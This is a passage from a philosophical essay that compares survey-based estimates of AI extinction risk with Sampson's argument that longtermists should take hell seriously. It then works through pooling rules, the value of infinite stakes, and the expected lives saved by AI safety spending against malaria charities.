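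The surveys are much less useful for measuring the risk. The superforecasters and the AI experts in the tournament answered the same question about extinction, and their medians imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths respectively. Their forecasting records don't favour either group, and neither figure has been tested in another answer format. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which figure is closer to the truth, but she will learn more from the evidence on alignment and disempowerment, the premises in Carlsmith's argument that remain most in doubt, than from another survey that asks the same question in the same way.

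## If surveys support taking AI risk seriously, do they support taking hell seriously?

Billions of people belong to religions that warn of hell, and some of them are philosophers who know the arguments on both sides. If a survey of AI researchers is reason enough to look into AI risk, surveys of religious belief might be reason enough to look into hell.

### Sampson's dilemma

Eric Sampson (2025), in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, presses a dilemma of this kind on longtermists, who think that improving the long-term future is one of our most important moral tasks. Sampson, a philosopher at Purdue University, defines a "religious catastrophe" as trillions of people or more going to hell, or something like it, for all eternity because they rejected the one true God or religion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

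1. A religious catastrophe would be at least as bad as the catastrophes that longtermists try to prevent.
2. It is at least comparably probable.
3. By longtermists' own standards, it is therefore at least as important.
4. So longtermists must either adopt its prevention as a cause, for instance by giving money to missionaries, or stop working on every risk whose reduction has a similar or lower expected value, which means most or all of them.

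Sampson supports the first premise by comparing a finite loss with an infinite one. Extinction would end a finite number of lives, and the universe will eventually run down anyway, but hell never ends. He supports the second with a list of estimates of existential risk over the next century, including 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet. Because the list includes such small risks, hell could belong on it even if it is unlikely.

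He doesn't ask anyone to believe in God, since a secular donor can fund missionaries without sharing their faith. His argument therefore avoids several familiar objections to Pascal's wager, such as that people can't choose their beliefs or that God wouldn't reward belief adopted for personal gain.

The fourth step is less secure than it looks, because what a longtermist has to give up depends on why she ignores hell. If she thinks it is far less probable than an AI catastrophe, she can keep working on AI. If she distrusts any calculation with infinite stakes, she can keep every finite cause. The dilemma does apply to someone who goes by expected value alone, but then it also applies to a donor who buys malaria nets, since these too have a lower expected value than preventing an infinite loss. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise.

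### Where the 6% comes from

Sampson supports the second premise with arguments for God's existence, such as the argument that the laws of physics seem fine-tuned for life. Sampson also cites the millions of people who have reported religious experiences and the fact that about 57% of the world's population is Christian or Muslim.

Sampson also counts philosophers among the most educated and sceptical people on the planet. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which polled a large number of professional philosophers, 18.83% accepted or leaned towards theism. He supposes that only a third of these believe in hell, and infers that about 6% of philosophers do. He calls this very conservative. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 77.77% were theists.

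This survey of philosophers compares well with the survey of AI researchers. About 23% of the philosophers invited completed it (1,785 of 7,685), compared with about 15% of the AI researchers, and adjusting for respondents' gender and specialism hardly changes the share of theists. But the relevant question was "God: theism or atheism?" The survey had no question about hell and didn't collect probabilities.

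Sampson's "third" is therefore a guess. Theists disagree about hell, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* notes that even those who accept the same texts as authoritative interpret them differently. Christian universalists believe everyone is saved in the end, but *Defending damnation* (2025) argues that they have to give up classical theism, the traditional philosophical conception of God. If that is right, more theists ought to believe in hell than Sampson assumes.

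A person can also believe in hell without believing in a religious catastrophe. For example, they may think that only the very wicked go there, whatever their religion. Sampson quotes a passage from the Gospel of Matthew in which people are sent to the eternal fire for giving no food to the hungry. Read literally, that passage supports famine relief more than missionary work, although the verses he quotes from the Quran do threaten disbelievers.

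One reader found a different error in Sampson's argument. Even if philosophers are unusually sceptical on average, the 6% who believe in hell may not be, just as we can learn little about a basketball team's shortest player from the team's average height.

### A share of believers is not a probability

Even if Sampson is right and exactly 6% of philosophers believe in hell, we can't conclude that hell has a probability of 6%. If every philosopher thought hell was 5% likely, the share who believed in it would be zero. Similarly, most of the AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% would presumably have said no if the survey had asked whether they believed that AI will wipe out humanity.

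To get from opinions to a probability, we need to know each person's credence and then choose a pooling rule, a formula that turns many people's probabilities into one. Imagine that 6 of 100 philosophers give hell a credence of 95% and the other 94 give it one in a million. Three common rules give these results:

- **Mean:** (6 × 0.95 + 94 × 0.000001) ÷ 100 ≈ 5.7%
- **Median:** one in a million, because the people in the middle are unbelievers
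- **Geometric mean of odds:** about 2.7 in a million

For the third rule, we convert each credence p into odds, p/(1 − p). This gives 19 for each believer and about 10⁻⁶ for everyone else. We then multiply all the odds together and take the hundredth root:

¹⁰⁰√(19⁶ × 10⁻⁵⁶⁴) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶

Only the mean is near Sampson's 6%. It is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the hundred has the correct credence and that each is equally likely to be the one. The believers then have a 6% chance of being right only because there are six of them.

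A problem with the mean is that the result depends on whether we average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose that all hundred philosophers learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if hell exists as if it doesn't. If they each update their credence and we then take the mean, it rises from 5.7% to only 6.0%, but if we take the mean first and update that, it rises to 38%. With the geometric mean of odds, the order makes no difference, because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten. However, a single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other 99 people think.

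These results also depend on the unbelievers' credence, which I made up. I used one in a million, but many atheists might say 1%.

| Pooling rule | Hell, if unbelievers say 1 in a million | Hell, if unbelievers say 1% | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.7% | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| Median | 1 in a million | 1% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7 in a million | 1.6% | 0 as answered |

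The last column shows zero because at least one in twenty of the AI researchers answered 0%. We can replace their zeros with a small number, and which one we choose matters little. Suppose 100 researchers gave answers generally lower than the real ones: 10 said 0%, 43 said 1% and 47 said 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1.2% if we count each zero as one in a million, and about 0.6% if we count it as one in a billion. The same change to the 94 unbelievers' answers lowers the pooled probability of hell from 2.7 in a million to about 4 in a billion.

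If the AI researchers meant the percentages they wrote, their mean and median are well above one in a million, and the geometric mean of their odds should be too once we replace the zeros with small numbers. Whether the probability of hell also passes that threshold depends on how we combine the estimates and on what the unbelievers think. Anyone who quotes the researchers' mean of 16.2% to show that AI is dangerous can't reasonably object to a mean of 5.7% for hell. They could object if they relied on the median instead, but only if most philosophers consider hell extremely improbable.

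### Would people believe it anyway?

Another reader thought that Sampson's evidence for hell, as opposed to God, was purely sociological, and that the beliefs of "apes" mostly tell us about ape psychology. The point behind the joke is a sound one about evidence. In terms of odds,

odds after hearing the opinion = odds before × P(opinion | true) ÷ P(opinion | false)

If parents would teach their children about hell just as successfully whether or not it existed, the last fraction is 1, and learning that many people believe in hell shouldn't change anyone's credence in it. The reader who spotted the slip about the 6% also suggested that people might invent such a belief because the threat of hell is useful for controlling others.

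An explanation like this weakens the belief's popularity as evidence that it is true, but doesn't show that it is false. The popularity may still be some evidence, since a God who wanted people to know about hell might well have made sure that many of them did.

The large number of believers in hell is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them learned the belief from Christianity or Islam, and Islam arose later and under Christian influence. If any two believers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for language models counts two billion believers as about two independent witnesses.

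*Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument*, a Substack essay, puts more weight on who the believers are. It argues that we should generally give a "non-trivial credence" to any view that many of the smartest people in history have held. A commenter objected that Newton was an alchemist. The objection has some force, but the cases aren't quite the same. Newton's interest might have been a sensible reason to give alchemy a small chance in his day. Chemists have since found out why alchemy doesn't work, but nobody has made a comparable discovery about hell.

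AI researchers' opinions could also have causes that have nothing to do with the truth, such as films, news stories and earlier surveys. The researchers' one advantage is that they build and test the systems they worry about, so their experience could have reassured them. But many of those in Field's study had never heard of instrumental convergence, and people who haven't considered how AI could become dangerous probably don't have much evidence to report. I doubt the survey alone should move anyone from one in a billion to 5%.

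### Specialists who choose themselves

Sampson's figure of 77.77% theists among philosophers of religion leaves out respondents who gave some other answer. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, which argues that philosophers of religion are the relevant experts, reports that 69.5% are theists when those respondents are included. About 17% of philosophers with other specialities are theists.

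Studying the arguments may persuade people, but believers also have more reason to take up the subject. If theists were roughly 15 times as likely as atheists to specialise in it, that alone would explain the gap. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) surveyed philosophers of religion about how upbringing and education affect their work. De Cruz also cites research in which theists responded more favourably than others to arguments for God's existence, so even the specialists' judgment of the arguments may partly reflect their prior beliefs.

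*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* replies that selection also works in the other direction. If students see philosophy as hostile to religion, believers will tend to avoid it, and the low share of theists among philosophers in general will be misleading too. This seems plausible, but it makes the survey less informative about God either way, so it doesn't help Sampson much.

The same suspicion applies to AI safety. The leaders at the 2026 summit, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 25%, chose their careers partly because they were worried. Anyone who discounts philosophers of religion for this reason should discount these leaders too. Without the specialists, the median among AI researchers in general is 5%, and it was the same among those who had hardly thought about the question. Among philosophers who don't specialize in religion, 17% are theists,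 and we still don't know what any of them think about hell.

### How far is it from God to hell?

Most of the arguments for God that Sampson lists would, at best, show that a creator exists. A religious catastrophe would also require that this creator has revealed a particular religion and that people who reject it suffer forever. The argument from Jesus's resurrection is one exception, since it would support Christianity in particular, though not any one Christian view of hell.

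Each extra step lowers the probability of hell, but as with Carlsmith's premises about AI, it is hard to make the final probability tiny. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that God exists. To put the probability of hell below one in a million, she must think there is less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that all the remaining steps are true if God exists.

One reason for such a low figure is that eternal punishment seems incompatible with a good God. Sampson replies that no one can be justifiably certain of this. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, mention several ways philosophers and theologians have tried to reconcile the two. People might freely choose hell, an offence against an infinite God might deserve infinite punishment, or the damned might go on sinning for ever. Jackson and Rogers claim only that there is some chance that one of these explanations succeeds.

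Sampson also asks where else philosophers claim that their arguments make them nearly certain that a widely believed thesis is false. One reader answered that many philosophical theses deserve an extremely low credence. Perhaps they do, but an argument against hell could be mistaken, and that possibility can easily keep the probability of hell above one in a million, as we saw with the atheist who is 99% sure of her argument. A credence below one in a million is much harder to defend for hell than for the stranger's promise, which competes with countless equally arbitrary stories.

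### Which religion?

Pascal's wager includes only one possible God. According to the many-gods objection, other gods might punish belief in that one, so every religion offers some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite punishment. Missionaries have the same problem, because converting people to one religion may condemn them under another.

Sampson answers by comparing two lottery tickets. One gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and the other a 1 in 3 chance. Both have infinite expected value, but nobody would be indifferent between them. He concludes that when payoffs are equal we should choose the most probable option, and that longtermists should divide their resources among religions in proportion to their probabilities. These two recommendations are somewhat inconsistent, since someone who could buy ten tickets would want the 1 in 3 ticket every time.

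The lottery example shows that religions don't have to be equally good bets. But a losing ticket pays nothing, whereas choosing the wrong religion could be worse than choosing none. Suppose a donor gives religion A a credence of 3% and religion B 1%, and pays to convert an atheist to A. Heaven counts as +1 and hell as −1.

- **B punishes all outsiders equally:** The convert gains 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 if we count both religions, because B would have condemned him anyway.
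- **B punishes followers of false gods ten times as severely as atheists:** He still gains 0.06 from A but loses 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 from B, so converting him does more harm than good.

Jackson and Rogers call this the Homer Simpson objection, after the cartoon character's worry that going to the wrong church makes the real god "madder and madder". They reply that most religions ask for many of the same things, such as prayer and help for the poor. They compare God to a parent with two children. One child comes to the anniversary party with the wrong present, while the other ignores the invitation and says the parent doesn't exist. *Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument* adds that a perfectly good being wouldn't be jealous.

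These are reasonable guesses about a good God, but they weaken the case for missionaries, because a God kind enough to forgive people for choosing the wrong religion might well forgive them for choosing none.

We can also imagine gods that nobody worships. A commenter on the Substack essay pointed out that for any god, there could be another who admits to heaven exactly the people the first one turns away. The philosophers Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested a version without gods, in which unknown laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers are willing to include this possibility, and accept that anyone who finds it likely enough should remain an atheist. They think most people will find some religion more likely.

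That is probably true, and the reversal test requires comparing the evidence for the two possibilities. But this means the wager can't replace evidence about which religion is true, and it was attractive because it seemed able to.

### When the stakes are infinite

If hell is an infinite loss, it would outrank AI even if only one philosopher believed in it, so the survey results hardly matter. Sampson needs hell to have a substantial probability mainly to answer people who would ignore it as they ignore Pascal's mugger. He allows that we may ignore threats with a vanishingly small probability, but denies that hell is one of them. He adds that if we should pay the mugger, we should also pay to prevent a religious catastrophe.

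Jackson and Rogers try to keep the infinite stakes while letting credences matter. They assume that a person can be happy forever but feel only a finite amount of happiness at any moment. To compare two eternities, they calculate the value of each over longer and longer periods and see what the ratio approaches. An eternity at 100 units of happiness a day is then a hundred times better than one at 1 unit a day, though both are infinite. This also answers the objection that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good as believing, because the coin toss halves the value.

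Their example is Peter, who gives 50% credence to atheism, 20% to universalism, 10% to a Platonic afterlife of 10,000 years, 10% to a Buddhist one of 100 trillion years, 3% each to Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam, and 1% to Christianity. In this deliberately simplified picture, the right choice gains 10 units a year and the wrong choice usually loses 10. The wrong choice loses 20 under Islam and Christianity, and nothing under universalism, which rewards everyone.

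For the first hundred years, atheism is Peter's best choice. After 10,000 years it is the worst. As time goes on, only the endless afterlives matter, and the yearly averages settle at:

| Peter's choice | Expected units per year |
|---|---|
| Islam | 1.5 |
| Mormonism or Hinduism | 1.2 |
| Christianity | 0.9 |
| Atheism, universalism, Platonism or Buddhism | 0.6 |

For Islam, the sum is 0.2 × 10 from universalism, plus 0.03 × 10 from Islam itself, minus 0.03 × 10 for Mormonism, 0.03 × 10 for Hinduism and 0.01 × 20 for Christianity. Peter should choose Islam, although he thinks it is only 3% likely. His 50% credence in atheism makes no difference.

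Other defenders of the wager rely on even smaller credences. *Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument* imagines someone who gives Christianity a 1 in 30,000 chance of being true, and a 10% chance that believing it would improve her eternity if it is. Her chance of benefiting from belief is therefore 1 in 300,000. The essay compares the value of that chance to the value of a career that reduced the chance of the world ending by the same amount. A chance of 1 in 300,000 is above Lewis's threshold of 1 in a million, but well below Buffon's of 1 in 10,000. The essay admits that its writer has not taken the wager.

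In *Surreal Decisions* (2021), Chen and Rubio use surreal numbers, a number system in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole. This also removes the problem with coin tosses, but their conclusion is less favourable to the wager. They argue that because of the many-gods objection, the best bet depends crucially on a person's credences. The wager therefore doesn't provide a reason for theism that is independent of the evidence.

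Neither method helps the case for prioritizing AI risk, because any finite loss still ranks below the infinite ones. Jackson and Rogers accept this and say that finite consequences should only break ties between infinite ones. On that view, it is unclear whether preventing human extinction would be good, because everyone born afterwards might go to heaven or to hell.

To avoid that conclusion, we have to limit the infinite stakes somehow. Jackson and Rogers set their own limit when they answer the objection that there are infinitely many possible gods. They say every decision requires us to leave some possibilities out. That is surely right, but if we may leave out invented gods because they are too improbable, someone who finds hell equally improbable may leave it out too. Jackson and Rogers also note that without a limit on momentary happiness, a "super-worldview" could win by promising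 more than all the others. One of Sampson's readers suggested such a religion, in which infinitely many people go to hell for each person judged to be bad.

If value has a ceiling, the credences matter again. Under the trillion-life ceiling used earlier, hell counts for at most a trillion lives, while a 1% risk of losing everyone now alive counts for about 79 million. Hell then outranks AI if its probability is above about 1 in 13,000. For a longtermist who thinks extinction would also destroy about a trillion lives' worth of future value, both losses are near the ceiling, so the more probable one ranks first.

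Another way to make hell finite is to care less about later years. In the most common kind of discounting, each year counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before. At 1%, an eternity counts for only as much as 100 years do now. Jackson and Rogers say that discounting still leaves potentially infinite consequences unless a person's concern for the future drops off sharply at some point, but this kind gives a finite total without a sharp drop. At the same rate, though, a life lived a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 of a life today, so longtermists can hardly use this solution.

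Longtermists need a solution to the problem of infinite value even if they have no interest in religion. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value whatever we do, many of the theories that support longtermism seem to imply that no action is better than any other. Sampson has found a real problem for longtermists, but it comes from infinite value, and no survey of philosophers could make it better or worse.

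### Using surveys in the same way for both

A fair comparison would ask philosophers and AI researchers the same kind of question. The organisers could ask philosophers how probable it is that people who reject the true religion will suffer forever, and AI researchers how probable an AI catastrophe is, and let both groups give answers as low as one in a billion. They would choose a rule for combining the answers before seeing any, and use it for both groups. They would also report specialists' answers separately, and ask respondents what had influenced their answers and what evidence would change them.

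Until someone does this, the existing surveys can support only a modest conclusion about hell. If we use a survey only to decide whether a question deserves attention, both religion and AI qualify. Nearly a fifth of philosophers accept or lean towards theism, which gives a person who has never thought about it good reason to spend some time on the arguments. Paying for missionaries would also require an estimate of how probable hell is and some confidence about which religion would save people from it.

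If a survey found that most unbelieving philosophers put the probability of hell at 1%, the pooled probability would be in the same range as many estimates of AI risk under all three pooling rules. Anyone who wanted to put AI first would then need a reason other than the survey numbers, such as better evidence of how AI could cause a catastrophe or a better idea of how to prevent one.

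## Which probability matters: that of the catastrophe or that of preventing it?

The surveys of AI researchers and the arguments about hell both concern the chance that something terrible will happen. Someone deciding what to do also needs the difference-making probability, the chance that a given action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This can be tiny even when the catastrophe is likely.

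### God's coin

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains the distinction with a story. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe.) At the end of time, God will toss a coin. Everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make the coin land heads, and will do so in return for your wallet. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

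The reply is no reason to pay him. Giving him your wallet changes the outcome only if he controls the coin and it would otherwise have landed tails. If your credence that he controls it is 10⁻²⁰, the probability of that is 0.5 × 10⁻²⁰. The story doesn't depend on God, and one reader noted that an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth would work just as well.

Let r be the risk of an AI catastrophe and f the fraction of that risk that an action removes. The difference-making probability is then r × f. Someone who answers the charge of Pascal's mugging with "the risk is 10%" has stated r, but f could still be a half or one in a trillion. The 10% is only an upper limit, since no one can have more than a 10% chance of preventing something that is 10% likely. The work would be hopeless if r were minute, but it could also be hopeless with a large r if f is small enough. Brennan's point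 that people in AI safety report ordinary probabilities therefore only partly answers the charge.

One reader defended the usual reply, arguing that people who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging are often objecting to a policy and tend to grant that strong action by society would greatly reduce the risk. In that case, only r is in dispute. Thornley accepted this for governments, but said he had mostly heard the reply given to individuals who worried they were being mugged into a career in AI safety.

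### Four hundred lives

The case for AI safety work doesn't have to involve future generations at all. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 5%, and a project removes one part in a million of that risk:

0.05 × 10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 400 lives

The project has only a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, but in expectation it does as much good as saving 400 people.

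Whether that is a good use of money depends on the cost. GiveWell estimated in 2024 that $3,000 spent on seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria could save a life. The forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* gives a range of $3,500 to $5,500 for GiveWell's four top charities. At $5,000 per life, $1 million saves 200 people. If the AI project also costs $1 million, it does twice as much good as the charity, but small changes to the inputs can reverse this.

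| Risk of catastrophe | Fraction that $1 million removes | Expected lives saved | Better than the charity's 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 | Yes |
| 5% | 1 in 1 million | 400 | Yes |
| 5% | 1 in 10 million | 40 | No |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 80 | No |
| 0.38% | 1 in 1 million | 30 | No |
| 0.38% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | No |

The two options break even when spending $1 million has a 200 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) chance, or 1 in 40 million, of preventing the catastrophe. If the risk is 5%, this means reducing it by one part in 2 million. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it means reducing it by about one part in 150,000. If saving a life costs only $3,000, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 24 million.

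### How much can one person change?

Thornley thinks an individual's chance of helping is high enough. He argues that the outcome with AI is still very undecided, and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence someone who influences someone who makes the decisions. He gives no figure, except that the chance is "way higher than 1 in a bajillion". One reader asked him for an estimate that accounted for everyone else trying to affect the same outcome.

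Degrees of separation are weak evidence of influence, because almost everybody is about equally close to a president. If all 8 billion people had equal shares in the power to remove a 5% risk, each share would save 0.05 lives in expectation. To match the charity's 200 lives, a person would need 4,000 times the average influence. Someone who works full-time in a small field might well have that much, but a person who writes one letter to a politician probably doesn't.

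The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* tries to put a number on a whole career. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so averting one is worth 8,000 present lives. In the post's simplest model, increasing the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, and each new person contributes equally:

0.10 ÷ 9,650 ≈ 10 in a million

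Another model, in which each additional person helps less than the one before, gives 49 in a million. Even the lower figure is equivalent to saving 80,000 lives, which would cost about $400 million through malaria charities.

These results depend almost entirely on the assumption that a larger field would remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk, an effect nobody has measured. If 9,650 more people would lower the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, each career would save about 80 lives in expectation, and someone who could instead donate $1 million would do better to donate it. A commenter added that most research has little value, and that other people would eventually have done some of the rest anyway.

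*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) uses much more cautious figures: a 0.1% chance that AI causes extinction in the next 100 years, and a cost of $1 billion to remove 1% of that risk. On these assumptions, a $10,000 donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, which would save an expected 0.8 lives among people alive today. The same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would save 2.5, so the malaria charity is about three times better if we count only present people.

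A higher risk makes any given f more valuable, though it can't show by itself that the work is worthwhile. On Kosonen's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, AI safety saves more lives per dollar than the malaria charity once the risk is above about 0.3%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is just above that. At 5%, the $10,000 saves 40 lives.

The lowest estimate comes from Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour for the next thousand years to surviving them, it could raise its chance of doing so by at least one percentage point. That would be about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, and if every hour helps equally, the difference-making probability is

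0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

At this rate, $1 million saves an expected 0.00016 present lives. Tarsney deliberately chose a figure that is almost certainly far too low, since early work on a neglected problem should help more than the average hour of work. He also cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That implies that $1 million has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, which amounts to 800 expected present lives saved.

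Todd's figure is 5 million times Tarsney's, and the break-even point of 1 in 40 million falls between them. The survey medians for AI risk range only from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the 10% in one version of the researchers' survey, a factor of about 26. We therefore know much less about f than about r. Tarsney's figure seems too low to take literally while so few people work on the problem, but nobody has shown that a typical project exceeds the break-even point.

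### Could the work make things worse?

The arithmetic so far leaves out the chance that safety work does harm. A reader of Thornley's essay objected that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. According to this reader, most people in the field think some respected approaches increase the risk but disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone who goes into AI safety should count both chances.

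This can easily change the result. Suppose the $1 million project will remove one part in a million of a 5% risk if it goes well, and add the same amount if it goes badly. If q is the probability that it goes well, the expected number of lives saved is

400 × (2q − 1)

The project saves more lives in expectation than the charity's 200 only if q is above 75%. At 60% it saves 80, and below 50% it does more harm than good.

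David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives an example of safety research that might backfire. Fully protecting the Earth from asteroids would require a way to deflect them. But some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose research into deflection, because companies or armies could use the same technology and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

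Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue more generally, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, that if safety measures allow people to build more powerful AI systems before one finally fails, the failure will do more damage, like a fall from higher up a cliff. Their argument depends on some system failing badly sooner or later. It no longer works if safety measures can prevent that failure or give people time to learn how to prevent it.

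People who do safety work aren't ideal judges of whether it helps. In a discussion titled *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale), a commenter who does this work thinks that people who have spent a lot of time on AI safety, the commenter included, are probably biased towards believing that it does more good than harm. Such a bias wouldn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of a q close to 100%.

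### One donor or a million?

A person who maximises expected value needs to know only that the expected number of lives saved is 400. Someone who ignores small probabilities must also decide which probability to compare with her threshold, because 1 in 20 million is below both Buffon's threshold and Lewis's. She will take AI risk seriously if she applies the threshold to r, but she will treat every project that might reduce the risk as worthless if she applies it to r × f.

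Kosonen objects to the second approach with a story about an asteroid that people can try to stop with many separate defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. In a similar case with numbers, each of a million donors can either save one person from malaria or pay for an interceptor that adds one in a million to the chance of stopping the asteroid. If they all ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000, they will save a million people from malaria, but the asteroid will then kill everyone, who would have survived if all the donors had bought interceptors.

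Kosonen concludes that a donor should plausibly consider what the whole group can achieve. A commenter on a summary of her paper replied that he couldn't see why this should matter to him, since he doesn't control what anyone else does. One possible reason he considered is that people should follow whatever rule would work best if everyone followed it, but he saw no point in planning for a world where everyone does. He found a second reason more plausible, that his own choice is evidence about what similar people will choose, but he doubted that this would make enough difference unless the universe contains a vast number of people like him.

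*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to what the donors want. In one of its examples, Jon can help the victims of a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes that it is severe, because he would then save more people. His benevolence is flawed because he cares more about his own contribution than about how many people die.

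Donors who choose a malaria charity because they want to be nearly certain of making a difference have a similar preference. Greaves and colleagues argue that if everyone is averse to risk in this way, the group can reach a result that is worse by its members' own standards. Someone who worries about how badly things might go for the world has no such reason to avoid a long shot. This argument seems right about the asteroid, but it doesn't show that malaria charities are the wrong choice for someone who thinks they save more lives in expectation.

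Whether to judge one donation or a thousand is the slicing problem again, but grouping donations doesn't make the mugger's claim more probable. If a million people hand their wallets to the same stranger, the chance that he is honest stays at 10⁻²⁰, because he is lying either to all of them or to none. Building a million interceptors does raise the chance of success, because each one can work where the others fail. AI safety projects probably fall in between. Different projects can succeed separately, but if the whole field has misunderstood the problem, funding more of them won't help much.

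A government can avoid most of these difficulties because its decision alone can change the risk substantially. If new rules cut a 5% risk of catastrophe by a tenth, they would have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing it, which is above anyone's threshold for ignoring small probabilities. The rules would save 40 million lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, they would be worth up to $200 billion.

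### Does the future have to be vast?

People who want to prevent extinction often count the lives of everyone who might exist later, which brings in a third probability, the chance that there will be a vast future to save. Kosonen calculates that even with her cautious figures, AI safety beats the malaria charity if humanity lasts another 265 years with a population that levels off at 11 billion, which is a reasonable assumption. Claims that preventing extinction is worth trillions of lives depend on a much longer future.

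Thorstad shows that such claims fit badly with a high risk. Assume that each century of human life has the same value v, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity gets through the present century, we can add that century's value, v, to the value of everything after it:

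v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

Now someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, so the action is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes it more likely that humanity needs saving now, but it shortens the expected future by the same factor. At a constant risk of 5% per century, humanity's chance of surviving another 100,000 years is about 5 × 10⁻²³, which is smaller than the woman's credence in the stranger's promise.

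Preventing extinction can still be very worthwhile on this model. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, a century contains the equivalent of 10 billion lives. The $1 million project, which removes one part in a million of the risk, is then worth 10,000 lives, 50 times as much as the charity. Counting the future has multiplied the project's value by 25 rather than by trillions. Thorstad allows that some projects may be worthwhile just for their benefits to people alive today.

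Astronomical figures require different assumptions. If each century is better than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but only modestly more if the risk stays high. If the value of each century grows linearly, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half as much as the present century. A fall in the risk itself makes the most difference. Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis, under which humanity faces high risk for a while and then becomes much safer. The table shows what the $1 million project is worth under different assumptions.

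| Who counts, and what happens later | Value of removing one part in a million of a 5% risk |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 400 lives |
| Future people too, with a 5% risk every century | 10,000 lives |
| Future people too, with the risk falling to 0.1% per century after this one | 500,000 lives |

The dangerous period has to be short for reducing the risk to be worth much. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second is almost certain to die whatever she does, so she should enjoy the time she has. Similarly, cutting this century's 20% risk of catastrophe by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, but only 0.4 centuries if it lasts for twenty.

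Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. People may grow wiser, but probably not by enough to make humanity hundreds of times safer. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but less obviously against a hostile AI that could follow people there. He leaves aside the argument that seems most important for AI, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Building the first very powerful systems may be a single dangerous step instead of a risk that returns every century. If so, the constant-risk model undervalues getting through it safely. But that conclusion requires some reason to think humanity would be much safer afterwards.

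Tarsney approaches the same question by comparing $1 million spent on preventing extinction with $1 million spent on public health. He looks only at benefits more than a thousand years from now. They end when something happens that would have made the rescue irrelevant. Humanity might die out later anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved to take its place. Using his very low estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, he calculates how rare such events must be for preventing extinction to come out ahead:

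- **If humanity settles other stars:** less than about one every 7,400 years.
- **If humanity stays in the solar system:** less than about one every 83 million years.

The first condition is plausible and the second is very demanding. But we don't know which future to expect, and when we average over the possibilities, the best ones account for most of the expected value. Tarsney gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars, 1 in 1,000 that such a civilisation is very stable, and 1 in a million that it uses whole stars to power computers running happy simulated minds. With these figures, preventing extinction is worth more than a hundred billion times as much as public health.

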